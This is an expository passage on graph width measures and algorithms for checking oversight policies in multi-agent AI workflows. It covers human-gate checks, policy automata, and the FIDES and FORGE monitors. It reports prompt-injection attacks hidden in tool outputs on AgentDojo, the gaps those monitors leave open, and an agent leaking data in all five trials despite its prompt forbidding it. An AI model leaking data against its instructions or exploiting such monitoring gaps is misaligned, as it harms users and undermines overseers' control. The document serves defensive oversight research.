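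*Courcelle's Theorem in Truly Linear FPT* (Korhonen, Lokshtanov and Saurabh, July 2026) shows how to find the exact width in time $O(n+m)+f(k)$, where $m$ is the number of edges. The part of the running time that depends on the width is added once, whereas in the table it is multiplied by the size of the graph. The algorithm finds the width but not a decomposition of that width. For some long grids, listing the bags of an optimal decomposition would take longer than the time bound allows, although an elimination order would be short enough to write down.

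These running times can include very large factors. *Optimized 2-Approximation of Treewidth* (2024) reduces the main factor in the factor-of-2 method from $1728^k$ to $81^k$, but that is still about $10^{19}$ when $k = 10$. Tamaki says the $2^{O(k^3)} \cdot n$ method does not seem to run efficiently in practice either.

Programs designed for practical use do much better than these worst cases suggest. Tamaki tested one on 100 difficult graphs from PACE 2017, a programming contest. About half had taken more than an hour on the contest's platform. Tamaki's program solved 72 within 100 seconds each and 98 within 10,000. It was slower than Tamaki's 2017 program on some easier graphs, so Tamaki suggests running the older program first with a time limit.

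The treewidth of a dense graph can be hard to compute even when the graph is of moderate size. *Positive-instance driven dynamic programming for treewidth* (2017), which introduced the older program, reports on a graph with 125 vertices and 736 edges. After half an hour, the lower bound was 36, while the best known upper bound was 60.

For many workflows, the simple bounds will be enough. Krone tested them on 200 PACE graphs with 48 to 3,706 vertices. The upper bound was usually close to the true width, while the lower bound was looser. On another graph, with 87 vertices, the bounds were 10 and 13, and the true width was 13. So if the bounds differ, the upper one is usually the better guess.

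Measuring a workflow in pieces can also help. If removing a single vertex or a clique splits the graph, one can measure each part together with the removed vertices, and the largest of these widths is the width of the whole graph. Krone tried this and related ways to split graphs on artificial graphs made of 2 to 14 dense clusters with few links between them. With these methods, many runs that had exceeded a one-minute limit finished in seconds. Teams of agents that communicate only through their leads would have a similar shape, but Krone did not test agent workflows.

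### When a large width is harmless

Complete graphs have the largest possible width for their size, but the logging check is trivial on them, as in the direct-links drawing of the 1,000-agent run. Finding the largest set of agents with no links between them is also trivial, because such a set can have only one member.

Clique-width reflects this simplicity. It is the smallest number of labels needed to build a graph with four operations: creating a labelled vertex, putting two labelled graphs side by side, joining every vertex with one label to every vertex with another, and changing one label into another. One can build a complete graph by creating a vertex labelled 1, then adding a vertex labelled 2, joining label 2 to label 1, and changing the 2 into a 1. Repeating the last three steps adds any number of vertices with only two labels, so the clique-width is 2.

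Small clique-width makes many checks about sets of vertices feasible, but fewer checks about sets of edges than small treewidth does. It helps mainly when large groups of vertices have the same neighbours. If a graph has clique-width $k$ and contains no two groups of $t$ vertices with every possible edge between the two groups, its treewidth is at most $3k(t-1)-1$. On sparse graphs, a large treewidth therefore implies a large clique-width.

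Deleting edges from a workflow graph never raises its treewidth, but it can raise its clique-width, because any graph can be made by deleting edges from a complete graph on the same vertices. Revoking a few permissions in a team where everyone communicates could therefore make the team harder to check with a method based on clique-width.

Clique-width is also difficult to compute, but one can approximate it through a related measure called rank-width (*Graph classes through the lens of logic*, 2025). *Almost-linear time parameterized algorithm for rankwidth via dynamic rankwidth* (2024) gives an algorithm for rank-width that runs in almost linear time when the rank-width is small. It also shows how to update a decomposition as edges appear and disappear, which could be useful for workflows that change during a run. However, the approximation is loose, since a rank-width of 4 guarantees only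 that the clique-width is between 4 and 31.

Twin-width can stay small on even more graphs. Its definition uses a sequence of merges, each combining two vertices into one, until a single vertex remains. If only one of the two merged vertices had an edge to some neighbour, the resulting edge becomes red, and red edges stay red in later merges. The twin-width is the smallest number $r$ for which some sequence of merges never gives a vertex more than $r$ red edges. Given such a sequence, an algorithm can efficiently search for patterns of a small fixed size, such as five agents that pass work round in a ring.

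But small twin-width does not help much with some optimisation checks, such as finding the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. In *Independent Set Hardness in Graphs of Bounded Twin-Width and Low-Radius Merge-Width*, Bonnet, Dumas and Duron (2026) prove that, under the Exponential-Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set whose size is within any fixed factor of the largest. This holds even when the twin-width is at most 4 and the sequence of merges is given.

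Pathwidth and vertex cover number are stricter measures than treewidth. Pathwidth is the smallest width of a decomposition whose bags form a path. It suits pipelines because a program can process the bags in order, without combining results from separate branches. A hierarchy in which each agent delegates to three others has treewidth 1, but its pathwidth grows by one with each added level.

The vertex cover number is the answer to the logging check. It is never smaller than the treewidth, because putting the whole cover in every bag, along with one other vertex per bag, gives a tree decomposition whose width is the size of the cover. Every problem that is FPT for treewidth is therefore also FPT for vertex cover number, and so are some problems that are W[1]-hard for treewidth. The vertex cover number is small when every edge touches one of a few hubs, as in the three-hub drawing of the 1,000-agent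 run.

The table compares these measures on four workflows. It also includes Kelly-width, a directed measure, assuming that edges point one way without loops in the first three workflows and both ways in the last.

| Measure | Chain of 1,000 agents | One lead with 999 workers | 32-by-32 grid | 1,000 agents, all linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treewidth | 1 | 1 | 32 | 999 |
| Pathwidth | 1 | 1 | 32 | 999 |
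| Vertex cover number | 500 | 1 | 512 | 999 |
| Clique-width | 3 | 2 | 33 | 2 |
| Twin-width | 1 | 0 | at most 4 | 0 |
| Kelly-width | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

### The directions that treewidth ignores

Computing the width ignores the directions of a workflow's edges, but a method that works along the decomposition can still use them. A small bag has only a limited number of possible arrangements of directed edges.

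The more serious objection is that treewidth can make a directed problem look harder than it is. In *Digraph Width Measures in Parameterized Algorithmics*, Ganian, Hliněný and colleagues (2014) give the example of finding a longest path, which is NP-hard in general but easy in a graph without directed cycles, even one with huge treewidth. An overseer could therefore easily find the longest chain of handovers in any workflow without loops.

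Several directed measures try to capture this advantage, and a pursuit game helps to explain them. A robber runs along the edges of a graph at great speed, while cops travel by helicopter and land on vertices. The robber can see where a helicopter is about to land and may escape by any route free of cops. On an undirected graph, the number of cops needed to guarantee a capture is the treewidth plus one. In the directed versions, the robber must follow the arrows:

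- For DAG-width, the cops can see the robber but may not return to a vertex they have left. (A DAG is a directed graph without directed cycles.)
- For Kelly-width, the same restriction applies, but the cops cannot see the robber, who moves only when a cop is about to land on the robber's vertex.
- For directed treewidth, the robber must stay among vertices that can all reach one another. The number of cops matches this measure only approximately.

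One cop can catch the robber in the expanded office. Its arrows form no cycle, so the robber can only move forward and eventually gets stuck at the send tool. The DAG-width and Kelly-width are both 1, while the treewidth is 3.

Kelly-width also has an elimination order, described in *The stable maximum nullity of digraphs and 1-DAGs* (2024). When we remove a vertex, we add an arrow from each vertex that pointed to it to each vertex it pointed to. The Kelly-width is one more than the largest number of outgoing arrows any vertex has when we remove it, in the order that makes this number smallest. In the expanded office, if we work backwards from the send tool, no vertex has an outgoing arrow when we remove it, so the Kelly-width is 1. If the reviewer could return drafts to the writing agent, the Kelly-width would rise to 2, but the treewidth would still be 3 because those two vertices already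 share an edge.

Small values of these measures make surprisingly few problems easy. *Are there any good digraph width measures?* (Ganian, Hliněný and colleagues, 2010) explains that some hard problems do not depend on the directions of the edges. An example is deciding whether agents can be sorted into three compartments with no two linked agents in the same compartment, which is NP-hard. Numbering the agents and pointing every edge from the lower number to the higher leaves no directed cycles, so the graph's DAG-width and Kelly-width are as small as possible, but the sorting problem is exactly as hard.

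The 2010 paper also asks whether a better directed measure could exist. It calls a measure powerful if every property in a broad class of properties about sets of vertices can be decided in polynomial time for each fixed value of the measure. The main theorem says that, unless P equals NP, no powerful measure satisfies all of these conditions:

1. The measure can stay small while the treewidth of the underlying undirected graph grows without limit. Otherwise it would offer little that treewidth does not.
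2. The measure does not rise when one deletes vertices or edges, or when one shortens certain chains of vertices without creating new routes between the junctions.
3. Given an undirected graph, one can quickly choose directions for its edges that keep the measure close to its lowest possible value.

To prove this, suppose a powerful measure satisfied all three conditions. By the first, it would be small on some graphs of arbitrarily large treewidth. A graph of large enough treewidth contains any given planar graph (one that can be drawn without crossing edges) as a minor. Deleting and shortening could therefore produce any planar graph with at most three neighbours per vertex, with each edge split in two, while the measure stayed small. The third condition would provide suitable edge directions. But these planar graphs can encode NP-hard problems, including the three-compartment problem on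 arbitrary graphs, so the measure would give a polynomial-time algorithm for them.

The second and third conditions both matter. If the second required only that deletions not increase the measure, an artificial powerful measure would exist. Without the third, one can define a measure that encodes the solution to the three-compartment problem in the edge directions. *Lower Bounds on the Complexity of MSO1 Model-Checking* (2011) proves a related negative result, assuming a strengthened form of the Exponential-Time Hypothesis.

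Directed clique-width is powerful, and the theorem does not apply to it because deleting an edge can raise it. It is defined like undirected clique-width, except that the joining operation adds arrows from one label to another. A graph's undirected clique-width does not determine its directed clique-width. If 1,000 agents all communicate with each other in both directions, both widths are 2. If each pair communicates in only one direction, chosen separately, the undirected width is still 2 but the directed width can be large.

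The 2014 paper compares these measures on a range of directed problems. Nearly all are FPT or in XP for directed clique-width, while many remain NP-hard on graphs with very small DAG-width. An exception is finding a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every vertex exactly once, which is in XP for DAG-width. *On (Directed) Width-Parameters of Geometric Spanners* (2026) describes this kind of problem as FPT for DAG-width, but the 2014 paper cites a proof that finding a Hamiltonian path is W[2]-hard, which makes an FPT algorithm unlikely.

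### A rule for choosing

An overseer can start by running the min-degree and min-fill rules and counting the edges per vertex. The choice then depends on the results and on the check:

- **The upper bound is small.** Use treewidth, whether or not the check involves directions. For a check that takes $2^k \cdot n$ steps, a width of 20 on 1,000 vertices means about a billion steps, or one second at the speed assumed earlier. Checks with faster-growing costs need a smaller width. If a few hubs account for every edge, try the vertex cover number as well.
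- **The graph is dense, and large groups of agents have the same links.** Use clique-width for checks about sets of agents, in its directed version if directions matter.
- **The upper bound is large, but there are no such groups.** Clique-width is unlikely to help. Consider twin-width if the check looks for a small fixed pattern. If the check follows the arrows and the workflow has few loops, look for an algorithm designed for acyclic graphs or for small DAG-width or Kelly-width.

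If none of these applies, the check may still be feasible on this particular graph despite its large width, so it is worth running a general-purpose solver with a time limit.

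## Checks that are cheap on every graph

Much of the policy checking that people now do on agent systems takes time roughly proportional to the size of the graph, whatever its width. For example, a complete graph on 1,000 agents has width 999, but finding everything that one agent can reach takes about a million steps, or a millisecond at the speed assumed earlier. An overseer who needs only checks like this can skip measuring the width.

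### Deleting the human vertices

A reachability search starts at one vertex, follows its outgoing edges and marks every vertex it reaches. It then does the same from each newly marked vertex until it finds no new ones. It follows each edge at most once, so its running time is linear in the number of vertices and edges.

Xavier and colleagues build several of their structural checks from such searches. A forward search from the entry finds exits that no run can reach, and a backward search from the exits finds steps from which no run can finish. Their human-gate check, the stricter of their two tests for human oversight, works like the earlier hand check of the office. It deletes the human vertices and searches from the entry for sensitive tools. If the search can't reach a tool, every route to that tool passes through a person.

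Suppose the office adds a refund tool that only the human reviewer can call, and counts both this tool and the send tool as sensitive. With the reviewer deleted, the search from the inbox goes as follows:

1. The inbox leads to the lead agent.
2. The lead agent leads to the search agent, the bug agent and the writing agent.
3. The search and bug agents lead only to the writing agent, which already has a mark. The writing agent leads to the send tool.
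4. The send tool leads nowhere, so the search stops.

The refund tool has no mark, so every refund must go through the reviewer. The send tool is marked because an email can go out through the lead agent and the writing agent without review.

The search from the inbox never marked the customer records because no edge leads to them, so it would also miss a direct connection from the records to an export tool. An overseer who worries about where data goes should therefore also search from the records, which still takes only linear time.

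### Rules about order

The human-gate check tests only whether every route includes a person, not what that person reviewed. An office would pass if someone screened the incoming mail but nobody read the drafts.

A finite automaton can check the order of steps in a run. It has a fixed number of states and reads the steps one at a time, changing state according to each one. Three states are enough for the rule that no draft may be sent before review. The automaton starts in "clear" and moves to "unreviewed draft" when the writing agent runs. From there, it returns to "clear" if the reviewer runs, or moves permanently to "violated" if the send tool runs.

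A search over pairs of a vertex and an automaton state checks every possible run at once. The office now has nine vertices and the automaton has three states, so there are at most 27 pairs. A search from the inbox in state "clear" reaches nine of them. Two of these contain the send tool, one in state "clear" for runs that came through the reviewer and one in state "violated" for runs that came straight from the writing agent. With $q$ automaton states, the search visits at most $q$ times as many vertices and edges as a search of the workflow alone, so for a fixed policy it is still linear in the size of the workflow.

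Xavier and colleagues provide a small language for such policies and a program that translates them into automata. Forbidding a tool takes two states, and requiring one step to follow another within $k$ steps takes $k+2$. However, their automaton for the rule that a review must follow each draft reports a violation only if a second draft comes before the review, so an office that drafts one reply and sends it unreviewed would pass. The three-state automaton above detects this case.

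They tested 15 policies on their 18 workflows, and no search needed more than 24 pairs (12 vertices times two automaton states). They also ran each workflow ten times with random choices. The search found every forbidden tool call and missing follow-up step that these runs revealed, plus a missing review on a path that no random run had taken.

The structural checks found defects in five workflows. Two had dead ends, one looped forever, one had a wrongly labelled router and one had a tool step that declared no tools. Ten workflows had no human step, although Xavier and colleagues consider some of these harmless. They deliberately put defects into the benchmark, so these numbers show that the program can find such faults but don't measure how common they are in real systems.

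The structural checks took 105 milliseconds on 5,000 vertices, 26 times as long as on 1,000. A linear method would have taken only about five times as long. The researchers attribute the difference to two checks that scan the list of edges inefficiently, which better code could fix.

### Combining policies

An overseer can check policies joined with "and" one at a time, because a workflow satisfies all of them exactly when it satisfies each one. For ten three-state policies on a workflow with 5,000 vertices, this takes ten searches with at most 150,000 vertex-state pairs in total. A single automaton for all ten has to keep track of every policy at once, which multiplies their state counts. It can therefore have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ states, giving about 295 million pairs on the same workflow.

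Policies joined with "or" can't be split into parts and checked separately. Suppose no single run may both read customer records and post to a public page. Every run must then avoid the records or avoid the page. If some runs read records and others post, but no run does both, the workflow satisfies the policy but fails each half when that half is checked alone.

The check becomes NP-hard, even on graphs of width 2, when the policy forbids any run from using every tool on a long list. The proof uses 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list. Any 3-SAT problem can be turned into a workflow that makes one two-way choice per variable, with the branches rejoining after each choice. Each clause has its own tool, and each branch calls the tools of the clauses that its choice satisfies. Some run uses every tool exactly when the 3-SAT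 problem has a solution. The graph is a chain of diamonds, so its width is 2, and the difficulty comes from the policy.

### Labels on data

A graph check before the run has to treat every permitted route as possible. A system can instead check each action when an agent attempts it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that does this with labels. Each piece of data has a label showing who may read it and whether its source is trusted.

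When an agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions on every input. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is. A language model's output gets the combined label of everything in the model's input, since it is hard to tell which parts influenced the output. Before each tool call, FIDES checks that consequential actions are based on trusted data and that outgoing information goes only to permitted readers. This takes a few label comparisons per call and needs no workflow graph.

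Incoming mail is untrusted, so applying this naively would stop the office from replying. FIDES therefore puts untrusted text in a variable that the planning model can refer to but not read. The planning model can have a separate model with no tools summarise the text, then send the summary without reading it. It can also get a yes-or-no answer from the separate model and read that. The office's lead agent could use this to check whether an email reports a bug, and a hostile sender would control only one bit of what the lead agent reads. The sender could still corrupt the summary, for instance by making the separate model return an empty one.

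Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that tools return. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner without policy checks. With the checks on, none succeeded against the ordinary planner or FIDES. The checks also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Averaged over the benchmark's four settings, the ordinary planner completed 84% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

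The labels don't cover everything an agent's behaviour reveals. If an agent calls one tool when a secret record contains "yes" and another when it contains "no", anyone who can see the calls learns which one it contains. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out nearly all outside actions after an agent reads confidential data.

### Rules over the history of a run

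Some policies depend on more of the history than a label records, such as whether a supervisor approved this particular agent in this session. The Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems, which its developers have since renamed FORGE, can enforce them. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, explain that it builds a graph of the run as it happens. The vertices are events such as messages, tool calls and results, with an edge from each event to any later one that it may have directly influenced. The overseer writes policies in Datalog, a database language made of if-then rules. To stop hostile text from causing a leak, the rules are roughly these:

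- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries a secret.
- Block any message to an outsider that is both tainted and carries a secret.

A program evaluates the rules by applying them repeatedly until they produce no new facts. If a rule has $r$ variables and the run has $N$ events and other items, there are at most $N^r$ ways to fill in the variables. The number of possible facts is also polynomial in $N$, and each round except the last adds at least one, so the process finishes in polynomial time for any fixed set of rules. For the three rules above, the process amounts to searching backwards from the message. The bound does not include the running time of outside functions that a rule calls, such as a classifier.

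These checks can stay fast even when the event graph has a very large width. Each model output depends on every earlier message in its conversation, so 100 successive outputs form a clique, and the width is at least 99. Palumbo and colleagues measured a median decision time of less than a millisecond with 32 agents running at once.

The exponent $r$ depends on the rules. Finding $k$ agents who have all exchanged messages with one another is the clique problem, which is W[1]-hard, and a rule for it needs at least $k$ variables. An overseer who keeps adding variables to the rules can therefore lose the speed of a fixed policy.

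*Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that the original Policy Compiler raised compliance from 48% to 93%, with no violations in monitored runs, so compliance must have counted something besides violations. In the newer tests by Palumbo and colleagues, an agent leaked data in all five trials even though its prompt told it not to, and FORGE prevented every leak. FORGE also eliminated the 40 unauthorized database accesses that a five-agent drug-safety system had made over 15 runs, and all 15 answers were still correct. On airline customer-service tasks, it raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%, because a blocked agent receives an explanation and can try again.

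They also ran FIDES's policy and one they wrote on AgentDojo. Their own policy checks whether the user asked for an action and where its target came from, so it can allow an action even after the agent has read untrusted text. All the configurations below also repeat the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
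|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Language model limits the available tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FIDES's policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Palumbo and colleagues' policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The two policies are about equally secure, but the newer one allows far more work. The experiment used the benchmark's ordinary agent instead of the planner that hides untrusted text, so it does not test FIDES as a whole. FORGE's guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and records every relevant influence. The attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final written reply, which FORGE did not check in this test.

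### Agents that are safe only apart

Suppose one agent can read customer records and another can post to a public page. Neither can publish the records alone, but they can do it together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models such cases with a capability hypergraph, in which a rule can require several capabilities at once to provide a new one. A set of capabilities is safe if no sequence of rules leads from it to a forbidden capability. Spera uses an example with three capabilities to prove that two safe sets can be unsafe when combined. This can't happen when every rule has a single requirement, because each capability the combined set can reach is already reachable from one of the two sets.

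Testing each agent separately is therefore not enough, but testing a given team is fast. The test keeps a counter of each rule's missing requirements. Whenever a capability becomes available, the test reduces the counters of the rules that need it, and when a counter reaches zero, it adds what that rule provides. With $n$ capabilities and $m$ rules of at most $k$ requirements each, this takes $O(n+mk)$ time. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) expresses the same rules as Datalog rules without variables, which lets an overseer update parts of the analysis after a change instead of starting again. Both versions assume that using a capability never exhausts it, so they don't model an approval that is valid for only one payment.

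Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-use tasks from two benchmarks had a step that needed several earlier results together. This suggests that rules with several requirements are common, though it doesn't measure how often they create a danger.

Finding the smallest unsafe team is much harder than checking a given one. Any graph can be turned into an instance of this problem by making each vertex an agent and each edge a capability that the agent at either end can provide. If the forbidden capability requires all of these, the smallest unsafe team is the smallest vertex cover, so the problem is NP-hard. Listing every minimal unsafe team can also be impractical. If a harmful action has 30 requirements, and either agent in a separate pair can meet each one, there are $2^{30}$ such teams, about a billion.

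To decide whether a given team is minimally unsafe, one can run the counter method on the whole team and then once with each member's capability removed. A team with 20 capabilities needs 21 runs. Spera mistakenly says that even this problem is coNP-complete, which would make a fast method very unlikely.

### Making several agents responsible for each harm

An overseer may also want to design a workflow so that more than one agent can prevent each harm. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, study this on a graph whose vertices are decisions and whose end points are harmful or harmless. They call an agent responsible for a harm if, at some point during the run, the agent could have guaranteed that the harm was avoided, whatever the others did. A system has $k$-oversight if every harmful run has at least $k$ responsible agents.

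Their algorithm decides whether some assignment of decisions to agents achieves this. It numbers the vertices level by level:

1. Harmful end points get 0, as does any decision whose options all lead to vertices numbered 0.
2. A decision without a number gets $i$ if one of its options leads to a vertex numbered $i-1$, or if all its options lead to vertices numbered $i$ or lower.
3. Anything still without a number at the end, including every harmless end point, gets infinity.

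$k$-oversight is possible exactly when every starting vertex has a number of at least $k$. In that case $k$ agents are enough, with agent 1 making the decisions numbered 1, agent 2 those numbered 2, and so on.

Suppose a refund needs two approvals in a row, either approver can stop it, and the harm is paying a fraudulent claim. The second approval gets the number 1 because one of its options leads directly to the harm, and the first approval gets 2. Two different agents can therefore both be responsible for any fraudulent payment. If the office lets the first approver pay urgent claims directly, the first approval also gets 1, so no assignment can make two agents responsible for every fraudulent payment.

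The algorithm takes polynomial time on every directed graph, including graphs with cycles. It checks only whether agents could have prevented the harm, so an approver who accepts every claim still counts as responsible. The decision graph can also be far larger than the workflow, because it may need a separate vertex for each history of choices. In an example from Mohsen and Naumov, six factories each choose between two lakes for their waste, so the decision tree has $2^6 = 64$ end points. With 30 factories there would be about a billion. In this example, merging histories that put the same amount of waste in each lake would leave at most a few hundred vertices after each choice.

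## Checks that a tree decomposition makes feasible

Choosing which agents and stores to monitor is one of the simplest oversight checks for which width matters. This is the logging check from the office example, in which every link needs a monitored vertex on at least one end. If the graph has small width, a short table for each bag is enough to solve it.

### Filling in the tables

The method starts at the outermost bags of the decomposition and works towards a final bag. Each bag's table has one row for every way of marking the bag's vertices as monitored or unmonitored. The row holds a single number, the fewest monitored vertices in the part of the graph processed so far that fit the row's marks and leave no link in that part uncovered. If nothing fits, the row is impossible. Three rules turn one table into the next:

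- To add a vertex, split every row in two. If the new vertex is monitored, the number goes up by one. If it is unmonitored, the number stays the same, but the row becomes impossible if the vertex has a link to another unmonitored vertex in the bag.
- To forget a vertex, merge the two rows that differ only in its mark and keep the smaller number.
- To join two branches that end in the same bag, add the numbers in matching rows and subtract the number of monitored vertices in the bag, because both branches have counted them.

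It is safe to forget a vertex once it drops out of the bags, because it never returns and each of its links has already appeared in some bag.

We can split the office at the lead agent and the writing agent. One branch contains the inbox and the search agent, and the other contains the bug agent, the customer records, the reviewer and the send tool. The first branch starts with a bag that holds the inbox and the lead agent. Monitoring neither is not allowed, monitoring one gives a count of 1, and monitoring both gives 2. Forgetting the inbox leaves two rows, both with a count of 1, because the inbox has to be monitored only if the lead agent is not. The method then adds the writing agent and the search agent, and forgets the search agent. This leaves a table for the lead agent and the writing agent. The second branch ends with a table for the same two agents, so the method can join the two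 tables.

| Monitored | Inbox branch | Reviewer branch | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| lead agent only | 2 | 5 | 2 + 5 − 1 = 6 |
| writing agent only | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 |
| both | 2 | 3 | 2 + 3 − 2 = 3 |

The answer is 3. Retracing the rows that produced it gives the lead agent, the writing agent, and either the reviewer or the send tool.

The table for a bag in a decomposition of width $k$ has at most $2^{k+1}$ rows, so the running time grows roughly as $2^k \cdot n$. The base of 2 is probably the best possible. The unmonitored vertices form an independent set (no two of them share a link), so finding the fewest monitors means finding the largest independent set. Lampis (2024) proves in *The Primal Pathwidth SETH* that a smaller base for independent set, even on path-shaped decompositions, would give a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, and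 vice versa. The same holds for many other checks, so improving any one of these table methods would improve all of them.

Other checks need more marks per vertex. Placing auditors who can watch their neighbours (the dominating set problem) takes three marks, because an agent can be an auditor, already watched, or waiting for an auditor that may appear in a later bag. The base is therefore 3, so at width 3 the check needs only 3^4 = 81 rows per bag, although it looked infeasible for ten auditors on general graphs. Joining branches is harder than in the monitoring check because an agent's auditor may be in either branch, and Lampis notes that the fastest methods use more sophisticated techniques for this step.

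### Three hubs and 999 helpers

In the three-hub drawing of Anthropic's 1,000-agent run, each of the 999 bags holds one helper, the lead, the repository and the database. Each bag's table has at most 16 rows, so the method fills in fewer than 16,000 rows, compared with the $2^{1002}$ ways to mark the whole graph.

After processing each helper, the method drops it and keeps eight rows, one for each way of marking the hubs as monitored or unmonitored. Three rows are impossible because the lead is linked to both stores, so both must be monitored if the lead is not. The row with all three hubs monitored has a total of 3 however many helpers there are. Each of the other four rows leaves some hub unmonitored, so every helper adds 1. After the last helper, the total is 1,000 for the row where the lead is the only monitored hub and 1,001 for the three rows with two monitored hubs, so the best plan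 is to monitor just the three hubs.

One could see this without tables, but the answer is less obvious when monitoring costs differ. Suppose that monitoring the database costs as much as monitoring 1,500 helpers, perhaps because it holds personal data. Monitoring the three hubs then costs 1,502, and the cheapest plan is to monitor the lead and all 999 helpers but neither store, which costs 1,000. The method finds this plan with the same tables if the rule for adding a vertex adds that vertex's cost instead of 1.

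An overseer can also give the problem to a standard MaxSAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy every hard rule and as many soft rules as possible. Each vertex gets a variable and a soft rule that the variable is false, and each link gets a hard rule that at least one of its ends is true. *Structure-Guided Automated Reasoning* (Bannach and Hecher, 2025) gives the known running time for MaxSAT as $2^k$ times a polynomial, where $k$ is the width of the graph that links variables appearing in the same rule. For this check, that graph is the workflow graph.

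### Courcelle's theorem

Designing a new table for each check would be tedious, and Bruno Courcelle proved in 1990 that it is unnecessary for any property that can be written in monadic second-order logic (MSO). "Monadic" means that variables may stand for single vertices or sets of vertices, but not for arbitrary relations between vertices. The basic statements in MSO are that two vertices are equal, that one has an edge to another, or that a vertex belongs to a set. These can be combined with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". MSO can also use labels, such as "human".

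For example, let $r$ be the customer records, $s$ the send tool, $E(x,y)$ an arrow from $x$ to $y$, and $H(y)$ the label "human". The rule that everything from the records must pass a person before it reaches the send tool is then

$$\exists X\,\bigl[\,r \in X \wedge s \notin X \wedge \forall x\,\forall y\,\bigl((x \in X \wedge E(x,y) \wedge \neg H(y)) \rightarrow y \in X\bigr)\bigr].$$

The set $X$ contains the places that unreviewed data might reach. It must include the records, and if it includes a place, it must also include everything that place's arrows lead to, except people. It must not include the send tool. No such set exists in the office, because $X$ would have to include the writing agent and therefore the send tool. If the office removes the shortcut from the writing agent to the send tool, the set containing only the records and the writing agent meets all three conditions.

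A reachability search answers this question on any graph, so the theorem is not needed here. But suppose the office wants to choose which agents will act as filters, with no two filters in direct contact, so that a compromised filter cannot mislead another. To express this in the formula, we replace the label $H$ with an existentially quantified set $F$, keep $r$ and $s$ out of $F$, and forbid edges inside $F$. The check is then NP-hard on general graphs, but Courcelle's theorem still gives a linear-time method on graphs of small width.

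*Model Checking for Metric Extensions of Monadic Second-Order Logic* (2026) gives the running time as $f(|\varphi| + k) \cdot n$, where $|\varphi|$ is the length of the formula and $k$ is the width. The method works because a processed part of the graph can affect the rest only through its bag. Two such parts are of the same kind if swapping them never changes whether the formula is true. For a fixed formula and bag size, there are finitely many kinds, so the method needs to store only the kind of each part. The table of numbers serves the same purpose in monitor placement.

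The theorem applies only if the formula stays fixed as the workflow grows. It does not cover the earlier NP-hard check on a chain of diamonds, because a longer list of tools needs a longer formula.

The theorem also extends to finding the smallest set that satisfies a formula, or the one with the least total weight, which covers both monitors and auditors. *Extending Courcelle's Theorem with Optimality Predicates* (Gima, 2026) lets a formula refer to the optimal sets themselves. This makes it possible to find the fewest monitors to fix in advance so that only one smallest plan remains. The office has two smallest plans, one with the reviewer and one with the send tool, so fixing the reviewer is enough. Gima's method takes time proportional to $n^2$ when the formula and width are fixed. However, if the inner optimum may depend on an earlier choice, as when an attacker responds to where the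 monitors are, the check can be extremely hard even on trees of depth four.

Korhonen and colleagues check MSO formulas in time $O(n+m) + f(k,\varphi)$, the same kind of running time they achieve for computing the width. They divide the graph into small pieces, work out in advance how every possible small piece behaves, and look up each one. They do not know how to extend this to problems with costs, because costs can make every piece different.

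### Sets of agents and sets of links

Some checks involve choosing a set of links instead of a set of agents. For example, an inspector might want a round trip that follows the workflow's links and visits every agent exactly once. Describing such a trip requires a variable for a set of links. MSO₂ is the version of the logic that allows this, while MSO₁ allows only sets of vertices. Courcelle's theorem holds for MSO₂ on graphs of small treewidth, but a similar theorem for graphs of small clique-width holds only for MSO₁.

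One can see why by placing a new vertex in the middle of every link, which turns sets of links into sets of vertices. This raises the treewidth by at most one. But for 1,000 agents who all communicate with each other, it raises the clique-width from 2 to at least 334. (The new graph has no two pairs of vertices with all four links between them, so the earlier inequality between the two widths applies with $t = 2$.)

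This difficulty probably extends beyond known methods. Gima cites a proof that some fixed MSO₂ property cannot be checked in polynomial time, even on complete graphs, unless the complexity classes E and NE are equal. These are the exponential-time counterparts of P and NP, and most researchers expect them to differ.

### The price of a general method

The function $f$ in Courcelle's theorem can be enormous. It contains a tower of exponentials, such as $2^{2^{2^k}}$, whose height grows with the number of times the formula switches between "there is" and "for every". Bannach and Hecher prove a bound with explicit constants. For a formula that switches once, like the information-flow rule above, the bound is $2^{2^{(k+9)|\varphi| + 3.92}}$ times a polynomial. With 30 symbols and the office's width of 2, the exponential factor is $2^{2^{334}}$. They also show that, under the Exponential-Time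 Hypothesis, their approach of translating formulas for a standard solver cannot avoid a tower almost as high.

Lokshtanov, Panolan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Bounds for Courcelle's Theorem*, give nearly matching upper and lower bounds. For a fixed formula, they show that a switch costs less than the older bounds suggest:

| Blocks of "there is" or "for every" | Example | Growth with the width $k$ |
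|---|---|---|
| 1 | some three agents all communicate with each other | polynomial |
| 2 | agents fit into three compartments without conflicts | exponential |
| 3 | rules with one more switch | double exponential |

The information-flow rule and the version with filters both have two blocks, so the amount of computation grows only exponentially with the width. A hand-designed table for a particular check can be far smaller. For example, the three-compartment check needs $3^3 = 27$ rows per bag at width 2.

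Lokshtanov and colleagues show that, if P differs from NP, no program can decide for every MSO formula whether a polynomial-time algorithm can check it on all graphs. Overseers therefore have to classify their checks case by case.

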